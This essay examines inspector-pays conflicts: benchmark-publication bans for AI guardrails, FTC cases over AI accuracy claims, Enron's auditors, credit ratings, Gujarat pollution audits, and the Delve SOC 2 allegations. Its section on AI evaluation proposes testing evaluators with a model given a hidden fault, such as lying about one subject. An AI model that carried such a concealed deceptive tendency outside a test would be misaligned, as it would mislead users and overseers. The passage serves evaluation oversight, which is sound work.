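Some software licences let customers test a product but forbid them to publish what they find. Lawyers call these DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by prohibiting customers from publishing benchmarks. Law Insider's *Product Benchmark Results* found one common version in 24 contracts. Under that version, the results are the vendor's confidential information even if the customer ran the test.

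Palo Alto Networks, which now owns the maker of LLM Guard, did not allow customers to "disclose, publish or otherwise make publicly available any benchmark, performance or comparison tests" under its *End User License Agreement* (2018). The ban also covered tests by contractors working for the customer. The company has since revised its licence, for example in its *End User License Agreement* (2025), so anyone planning to publish a test of its AI products should check the current terms.

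At least one AI company has a similar rule. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools rather than guardrails, has *Enterprise Terms of Service* that forbid customers to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information" about its services. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI security vendors' licences, so it's unclear how common these clauses are in them. Li and colleagues, ML6 and Wavestone have published comparisons that cover some of the best-known guardrails, whether or not the vendors approved.

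Vendors have a reasonable argument for these clauses. A careless tester can damage a good product's reputation, as may have happened to Falcon, and a detailed report on what a guardrail misses could help attackers. But a ban on publication suppresses careful tests along with careless ones, and it leaves the vendor free to advertise the results it likes. Suppose five customers test a guardrail and find that it catches 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 97% of attacks. The average is about 81%, but if the vendor controls publication, the public may see only the 97% result.

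A narrower restriction on publishing benchmarks could address most of the vendors' concerns. Amazon's cloud terms have allowed customers to publish benchmarks if they include enough information for others to repeat the tests and let Amazon test the customers' own products in return. A guardrail vendor could also require a short delay before publication to give it time to fix serious faults. Under such terms, CrowdStrike could have discovered from the published settings that NSS Labs had not enabled Falcon's prevention features.

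### Action against unsupported claims

Regulators can demand a vendor's evidence even if customers can't. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, settled with three companies over claims about AI products. None sold guardrails for AI models, but two sold detection products, which raise similar questions about errors. The companies settled the FTC allegations described below, and no court tested them at trial.

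Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that look for weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that Evolv had claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After school officials made the system more sensitive, the FTC said, it had a 50% false-alarm rate. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, the complaint also said that the scanners detect only metal. The proposed order banned unsupported claims about the scanners' performance and required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

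IntelliVision advertised facial-recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias" and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for the first claim and had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, along with software-generated variations of those images. Results from a US government testing laboratory also undermined the company's claims, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The FTC's final order, issued in January 2025, prohibits IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support them. The order lasts for 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

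Workado claimed 98% accuracy for a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC said that independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, barely better than chance. The tool did poorly because its underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy.

The Workado order gives outsiders the most to check. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company must post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim about how well a detector works. It must also keep the evidence and notify eligible customers of the settlement. The FTC finalized the order in August 2025.

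The FTC's head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, said when announcing the case that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate AI companies to reach customers. This is close to Akerlof's argument about lemons. The Evolv case suggests that the FTC will act when the buyers are institutions such as schools rather than individual shoppers, so companies that buy guardrails might benefit too.

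Such a case would probably be harder to bring against a guardrail vendor. Investigators can establish whether a scanner missed a knife or whether a person wrote an essay. But a vendor that claims to stop 99% of attacks can produce a list of attacks of which its product stopped 99%, and the FTC would have to show that the list misled customers about the attacks they would face.

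## When the inspected party pays the inspector: financial audit, credit ratings and the Gujarat experiment

Most of the evidence on paid inspection comes from outside AI. Companies have long chosen and paid the accountants who check their books, the agencies that rate their debt and, in some places, the engineers who measure their pollution. Usually nobody can compare the inspector's report with the truth until something has gone badly wrong. An exception is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers sent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements and changed how half of the factories got their auditors.

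### What a harsh report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five years. The auditor finds a serious problem and can either report it plainly or play it down. Reporting it plainly carries a 50% chance of losing the client. Playing it down carries a 5% chance that the problem will come to light and cost the auditor $20 million in fines and damages.

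Expected cost of a harsh report: 0.5 × 5 × $1 million = $2.5 million

Expected cost of a soft report: 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million

The soft report is $1.5 million cheaper for the auditor, and the client didn't have to offer a bribe or even ask for a soft report. The harsh report becomes cheaper only if the chance of a penalty rises above 12.5%, the penalty rises above $50 million or the annual fee falls below $400,000. If the auditor also sells the client $1 million of consulting a year, the expected cost of a harsh report doubles to $5 million. If someone else assigns the auditor and the client can't dismiss it, a harsh report costs the auditor nothing, and even a 5% risk of a penalty is a reason to be honest.

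Many auditors would report the problem anyway because they take their work seriously. The calculation also treats the firm as one person. In practice, the partner in charge of a large account may lose most of their income if the client leaves, while hundreds of other partners share the cost of any penalty. That partner can therefore be strongly tempted to sign a lenient report even when the risk isn't worth it for the firm. A start-up that shops around for a security compliance report creates the same temptation on a smaller scale.

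### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen was then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world.

Some of Enron's investments were losing value that year. Enron set up companies, known as the Raptors, that promised to cover the losses, so it could leave them out of its reported earnings. But the Raptors' main assets were Enron's own shares and promises of more, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Andersen accepted this accounting, which hid almost $1 billion of losses in about a year. Enron's own investigators later found that, on top of its audit fee, Andersen had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on a group of deals that included the Raptors.

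Andersen's partners knew Enron was a risky client. In February 2001 they discussed the conflicts of interest of its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who earned money from a partnership that did business with the company. According to Fox News (2015), they estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and decided they could manage the risk. Enron was also able to get rid of a critic without dismissing its auditor. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen took Carl Bass, an internal expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, off Enron matters.

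By October 2001, Andersen had concluded that some of the accounting it had accepted was wrong. Enron cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion and went bankrupt in December. Andersen's staff had meanwhile destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen gave up its US licences. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but the damage to Andersen's reputation prevented a comeback, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

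The consulting fees attracted the most criticism, but in July 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) still considered whether they had compromised Andersen's independence an open question. The $25 million audit fee alone would have been reason enough to keep Enron happy, so banning consulting would have reduced the temptation but not removed it.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies whose accounts they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from a company's executives to a committee of independent directors, and required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets,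 supervises the PCAOB. Public companies and brokers must pay a fee to fund the PCAOB, so they can't move their money to another inspector after a bad inspection.

In the example above, the consulting ban reduces what the auditor can lose by being harsh, and inspections increase the chance that someone will discover a lenient report. But the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues point out that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

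Research suggests that the inspections helped. More than 600 small auditors left the US market after the Act, and a 2011 study by DeFond and Lennox found that they had been of lower quality than those that stayed. A 2016 study by Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors of US-listed companies more often warned that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, if the PCAOB could inspect them. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ from others in other ways, but the result suggests that oversight can improve audits even when the client still pays.

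The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and has to publish its findings. The most widely used figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the "Big Four" firms together, it was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reports 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms. Across all inspected firms, the rate fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. The PCAOB also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

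An auditor can lack evidence for accounts that are nevertheless correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte, so these rates don't mean that a quarter or a third of companies' accounts were wrong. The inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* therefore cautions against comparing firms or years. The Center represents audit firms, but its statistical point is sound.

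The latest improvement may be too large to take at face value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years. If the Big Four's earlier trend had continued, their combined rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%. By the article's calculation, chance alone would produce a drop as large as theirs about once in 14,000 times, so either the audits improved sharply or the inspections changed.

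The article suggests that changes in the inspections may help explain the 8% figure. Since early 2025, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private before publication. The board dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but the 2026 dates span nine weeks, which might mean that some firms contested their findings. This is speculation, as the article says, and the law would prevent the PCAOB from confirming or denying it. Audits by the largest firms have probably improved since 2023, but the 8% figure is poor evidence of how much.

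### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the highest grade. Investors used to buy ratings by subscription. In the early 1970s, the agencies began charging the borrowers instead.

The conflict mattered most for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the AAA tranche last. Investors accept a lower return on AAA debt, so a bank earns more from a CDO when an agency approves a larger AAA tranche. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $736 billion of CDOs and $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans.

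Many of these ratings proved badly wrong once American homeowners began to default. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that more than 11,000 downgrades affected securities rated AAA. These downgrades don't prove that payment biased the agencies, because the agencies may have honestly failed to foresee the fall in house prices, as many investors did.

Better evidence comes from comparing an agency's ratings with the output of its own model. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the agency's model implied. The agency made the biggest upward adjustments to CDOs for which the model allowed only a small AAA tranche, and CDOs with bigger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Adjustments made for good reasons should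 have made the ratings more accurate, but the study found that the unadjusted model was more accurate.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared one agency's ratings department, which dealt with new CDOs, with its surveillance department, which monitored them afterwards and had different financial incentives. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs it treated most favourably were more likely to be downgraded later. If the ratings department had followed the surveillance department's procedures, 19.7% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the main criteria. Both departments worked for the same agency, so a general failure to foresee the housing crash can't easily explain the difference.

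Even when every agency is honest, a borrower can also get a flattering rating by hiring only the one with the most favourable opinion. This practice, known as ratings shopping, is similar to a guardrail vendor publishing only its best test result. Benmelech and Dlugosz found suggestive evidence of it, since tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008.

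Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found instead that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which doesn't fit pure shopping. The agencies also adjusted ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which the paper calls catering. This study measured defaults while the other study measured early downgrades, and both practices may have occurred. The difference matters for reform because requiring issuers to disclose every rating they had sought would help investors spot shopping, but wouldn't show them that an agency had relaxed its standards to keep up with a rival.

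Regulators have mostly left the payment arrangement alone. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings up front, which made it harder to withhold the fee from a strict agency. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to complex securities such as CDOs. The final law required the SEC only to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

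### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat has required pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court ordered them for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

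Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. Properly auditing a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to the new system and 240 stayed in the old one.

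| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool raised for the study |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat checks | None until a final comparison | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | In the second year |

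Engineering colleges carried out the repeat checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the repeat checks found that only about 56% were, so auditors had falsely passed roughly 29% of readings. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles from boilers, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, whereas the repeat checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Many auditors seem to have made up a number that would pass without attracting attention.

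The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year) and reported more violations under the new one, so the result can't be explained by better pay attracting better auditors. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives was enough to make the same firms much more honest, although some psychologists have argued that auditors who are close to their clients can't be impartial even if they want to be.

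### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. J-PAL is a research network that Duflo co-founded, so it has an interest in the study's success.

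Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been chance. The reduction also came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants probably responded because an honest report put them at the greatest risk of action by the regulator. It warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases when the plant was only slightly over.

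The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell by nearly half, to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations. They also estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

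### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fixed fee and the repeat checks, because every plant in the new system got all four. The researchers had too few plants to test each part on its own, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked the results, and plants could still look for a lenient auditor if checks were introduced without random assignment.

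The bonus started a year after the rest of the new system, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The timing suggests that auditors became more accurate, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonus, so something else might have changed that season. They found weaker signs that a recent repeat check made auditors more careful in their other work. Central payment is the part reformers most often want to copy, but the experiment doesn't show what it would do by itself.

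Gujarat adopted a version of the new system across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, but no longer choose the auditor. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the research, expert academic auditors recheck the work. 3ie also attributes the reform to unusual conditions, including a court order requiring the audits and broad agreement, even among the plants and auditors, that the old system was failing. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the statewide scheme. The original experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with auditors.

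### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

Defenders of client payment argue that an auditor's reputation is its most valuable asset. Investors will pay more for a company's shares if they trust its accounts, so an honest company gains from hiring a strict auditor. An auditor that sells one false report puts the fees from all its other clients at risk and may face lawsuits. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange were already paying outside auditors before US law began to require it in the 1930s, which supports this view. Client payment also lets a company choose an auditor that knows its industry and keep one that has already learned its business.

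*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the argument about reputation directly in Gujarat by measuring the accuracy of 17 auditors that plants had chosen themselves. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. But the auditors varied widely, and some were accurate. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, and its clients received about 22% fewer costly penalties. With so few auditors, the pay difference could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide.

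Reputation supported a few honest auditors in Gujarat, but most plants wanted a passing report more than a credible one, so the market as a whole did not become honest, even though the head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good. Rating agencies faced a similar demand. Many investors needed an AAA label to satisfy rules about what they could hold, and some may have cared more about the label than its accuracy. A company that wants an AI audit only to satisfy a customer's checklist would also give its auditor little reason to be strict.

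Andersen's case supports both sides. Its clients left within months, which shows how much damage losing a reputation can do. Yet Enron's fees in 2000 were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the risk of losing the rest didn't stop its partners from accepting the Raptors. They may have underestimated that risk or cared more about their own largest account than about the firm.

Liability has often come too late to affect the people who made the decisions. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the US government and several states over its ratings before the financial crisis, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. By then, the analysts involved had left or had received a decade of salaries and bonuses. Regulators may also hesitate to destroy a firm that the market needs. In 2005, after Andersen's collapse had left only four large accounting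 firms, US prosecutors let KPMG avoid trial over illegal tax shelters in return for $456 million and a change in its conduct.

The evidence on PCAOB inspections is more favorable to client payment. Lamoreaux's results suggest that regular inspection can make client-paid auditors more careful, presumably because they are more likely to be caught. This supports a weaker claim than the one about reputation, since someone independent must still check the auditors and be free to publish the findings.

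### What AI evaluation lacks

The evaluation of advanced AI lacks several things that made the Gujarat reform possible. A pollution auditor could compare a reading with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre. No comparable unit exists for how readily a model deceives its users, and no law sets a limit on it. Two honest evaluators might also reach different conclusions because they tested different situations, so a regulator that cut an evaluator's pay for disagreeing with a second one could punish the evaluator who ran the better test.

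Gujarat also had about 40 certified audit firms that did much the same work at hundreds of plants. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and few organisations can evaluate those models thoroughly. If a regulator assigned five evaluators at random to five developers each year, every evaluator would have a one-in-five chance of getting the same developer again and would soon have worked with most of them. An evaluator who hoped for a job or consulting contract from a developer would still have a reason to be lenient. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so reassigning them often could make their reports worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

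An evaluation is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because the second evaluator would need the same version of the model and the same access, including to any confidential information the first one used. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave most other audits to private firms under public supervision. Their comparison describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure how well the auditing works.

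Gujarat's plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Changing who pays AI auditors may produce more honest reports, but a developer has less reason to fix the problems a report reveals if nobody will act on it.

Repeat checks could still work for narrow tests, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions in response to a fixed set of prompts. A regulator could have a second evaluator rerun a random fifth of these tests. The economist David Rahman proposed that an employer should sometimes secretly change what an inspector should detect and see whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could similarly check broader AI evaluations by giving evaluators a model with a hidden fault, such as a tendency to lie about one subject. An evaluator that missed the fault might be careless rather than dishonest, but either would be worth knowing before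 anyone relied on its reports.

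## Delve and the trade in security compliance reports

Software companies that hold other people's data often have to show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on their security. The accounting firm usually gets its fee from the company it inspects, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. In March 2026, an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, of writing the auditors' conclusions before anyone had looked at the evidence, which Delve denies.

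### What the auditor signs

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, owns the standard, and only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign a report. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 "is not a certification". The auditor gives an opinion on one company's controls, the procedures and settings that protect its customers' data. An examination can cover any of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system handles data correctly). Two companies can therefore both have SOC 2 reports that cover quite different things.

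The report opens with the auditor's opinion and a signed statement by the company's managers. A description of the system comes next, followed by a list of controls with the auditor's test of each one and the result. The company writes the description and usually helps choose the controls, but the tests and results have to be the auditor's own work.

In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether a company's controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, if a company promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day, the auditor for a Type I report checks that it has a procedure for this. For a Type II report, the auditor also samples the employees who left during the period and checks when the company closed each account.

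### Why customers ask for the report and seldom read it

A bank that buys software from 300 suppliers can't inspect them all, so it asks each one for a SOC 2 report. Chio writes in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that once a supplier hands the report over, everyone relaxes and moves on. Chio's company, Coverbase, sells software for assessing suppliers, so it benefits if buyers decide that a SOC 2 report isn't enough. But Lazzarotti also warns against treating the report as a formality in *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary from the law firm Jackson Lewis.

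The fullest testimony is in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the long post that made the allegations. Its anonymous authors say they worked for companies that used Delve. One writes that quite a few of their company's large customers never opened its report. Others read it closely, asked for the results of a penetration test (a simulated attack) that had never taken place, and delayed or dropped the purchase. This is one company's experience, and there don't seem to be any figures on how many buyers read the reports they collect.

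The employee who collects the report often has little reason to study it, because if the supplier later loses the bank's data, the employee can show that the file was complete.

### Who pays whom

Compliance automation platforms such as Vanta, Thoropass and Delve sell software that gathers evidence for an audit. A good platform can connect to a company's systems and collect data automatically, so the company doesn't have to send dozens of screenshots. Most platforms aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign reports. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and send their customers to them.

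| | Whom it pays | Where its money comes from | What it gains from a quick, clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company seeking a report | The platform and the auditor, separately or as a package | Its own customers | It can close sales sooner |
| Automation platform | The auditor, if it sells a package | The company | It can advertise speed and a record of passes |
| Audit firm | Sometimes the platform, for access to evidence | The company or the platform | It can sign more reports and get more referrals |

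A strict auditor in one of these networks may risk losing the platform's business as well as the single client in the earlier client-pays calculation. Suppose a small firm gets 200 clients a year from one platform and charges each $2,000. If a harsh report on one client leads the platform to send its customers elsewhere, the firm loses $400,000 a year.

The AICPA's ethics staff recognise this danger. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns auditors about depending on one platform for referrals, and about contracts in which the platform sets the audit fee or deadline. Some contracts may require the auditor to pay the platform for access to evidence, or bar the auditor and the platform from disparaging each other. A non-disparagement clause may prevent the auditor from telling a client that the platform's evidence is poor.

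Thoropass has its own accounting firm, so it doesn't need a referral network. YesPress' promotional profile *Thoropass* reports that customers get an auditor on the first day and have completed SOC 2 audits up to 60% faster. Early contact with an auditor can prevent wasted work. But the auditors and the people selling the software share an employer, which could lose software revenue if a strict audit drove a customer away.

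Prices can fall a long way when buyers mainly want the document. The DeepDelver author says Delve first asked for $15,000, came down to $13,000, and then offered $6,000 after hearing about a competitor. The $6,000 offer included a 200-hour penetration test and an audit against ISO 27001, an international security standard. Even if the full price had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. According to the author, the customer never got the test, and Delve said an automated scan was enough.

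Cheap audits aren't necessarily bad, since software can do some of the work that auditors used to charge for. The senior accountants who criticise fast reports in the *Journal of Accountancy*, which the AICPA publishes, work for firms that compete with the cheaper networks, but their criticism was specific. In February 2026, the month before the allegations against Delve, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said of such suppliers that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find them identical except for the client's logo.

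### What DeepDelver found in the leaked files

Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded Delve in 2023. It went through the start-up programme Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025 at a $300 million valuation. That December, an unknown sender emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that anyone could open a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports. DeepDelver's post followed on March 18, 2026, according to Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*.

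DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and alleged that 493 were nearly identical, based on a search for particular sentences. One sentence about endpoint security appeared in 493 reports, as did a garbled one about cloud infrastructure, and a sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. These repetitions show that the reports came from a common template, which would matter little if the template only described security measures that many companies share.

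The auditor's part of the reports is harder to explain. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and DeepDelver says all of them had the same tests and results. Each one stated, for example, that the auditor couldn't test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. Suppose that each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for three months, which is generous. The chance that all 259 did so would be:

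0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017

That is about one in 600,000. The sentence must have been in the template. Nobody had checked it yet, and possibly nobody ever would.

DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's verdict, although the customer hadn't yet supplied a description of its system or a signature. Some rows in the spreadsheet contained only test entries such as "sdf" or "g", and the reports generated from them also included an auditor's conclusions. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a related allegation that reports marked controls as effective although evidence of access reviews, logging or incident tests was missing.

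The third allegation is that the audit firms approved whatever Delve sent them. DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's recent customers used one of two connected firms, Accorp and Gradient. Much of the post tries to show that both operate from India, although Delve advertised auditors based in the United States. If so, Delve misled its customers, but an auditor's location is poor evidence of the quality of its work. DeepDelver also compared drafts with final reports for a few companies and found that the auditor's only change was to add a digital signature, which is better evidence. An auditor could have tested everything and found nothing to correct, but that is hard to believe of a report containing the sentence about departing customers, unless the company really had lost none.

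The authors had used Delve's reports to win business themselves, and they are anonymous, which makes them hard to question. But they published the leaked files, so anyone can repeat the searches.

### Delve's reply

Delve says in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it doesn't issue reports. It gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers can choose an auditor from Delve's network or bring their own. Delve also says that the "pre-filled" board minutes and policies in its software are templates, which customers are responsible for correcting.

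Delve says some overlap in the text is to be expected because most platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on the same standards. It adds that auditors supply the templates. This explains the shared descriptions and could explain the shared tests, since an auditor may reasonably test the same control the same way at many companies, but it doesn't explain the results. A template might contain "no exceptions noted" as a default for the auditor to replace, but then the report would be clean even if the auditor did nothing.

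After the December email, according to DeepDelver, Delve published an article claiming that "no two audit reports are the same". Kaushik told customers that the email was AI-generated and its claims were false, but confirmed that someone had mistakenly made public a document with links to draft audit reports. Both sides therefore agree that the drafts exist, but they disagree about what the auditors did afterwards. The auditors' working papers would settle this, but they aren't public.

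### Customers, investors and accountants respond

Delve soon offered every customer a free second audit by a different firm, a free penetration test and a letter from the auditor to show to worried buyers. It also promised to label its templates more clearly and let customers see its messages to auditors. These measures were sensible, but a customer who accepted a second auditor introduced by Delve would still be relying on Delve's choice.

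LiteLLM, which makes widely used software for connecting to AI models, dropped Delve after a malware incident and said it would redo its certifications using Vanta and an independent auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms, but Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it was not a Delve customer. Both reports could be true if Lovable had already left Delve when it said this.

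Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and Kocalar wrote that the two had "parted ways", according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. The investment firm Insight Partners, which had led the $32 million round, deleted posts about Delve and later restored the main one. The audit allegations may not have been the only cause, since Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* also describes an accusation that Delve had taken open-source code.

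In April, several people sued Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, over a data breach. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* blames the breach on Mercor's trust in Delve, but its publisher, Captain Compliance, also sells compliance services. The piece describes a class action in which Lisa Gill alleges that Mercor failed to maintain basic security, a claim a court can decide without ruling on whether anyone fabricated an audit. In late May, Chio still called the allegations against Delve unproven.

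The AICPA announced in *System and Organization Controls* that it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It said it would act against any members who had broken its standards and could refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that license accountants. It isn't clear whether any firm has lost its licence as a result.

The AICPA also began revising the standard. In October it proposed new criteria for judging controls, with comments open until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A second proposal concerns how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Better criteria may make honest reports more useful, but an auditor can still sign a report without checking whether the company meets them.

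### Why it took a leak

Any single report in the leak might have passed for a genuine audit. The copying became obvious only when someone compared several reports, and hardly anyone could do that. Auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to readers who know the system well enough to understand them, because the details could help an attacker. A buyer usually sees one report per supplier, and a Delve customer normally saw only its own.

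Customers who suspected something also had reasons to keep quiet. The DeepDelver author describes accepting false policies and watching Delve's software give a buyer answers that described security measures the author's company didn't have. "We kept our mouths shut," the author writes, because the answers helped win the sale. A customer who complained would have cast doubt on its own report and on what it had told its buyers.

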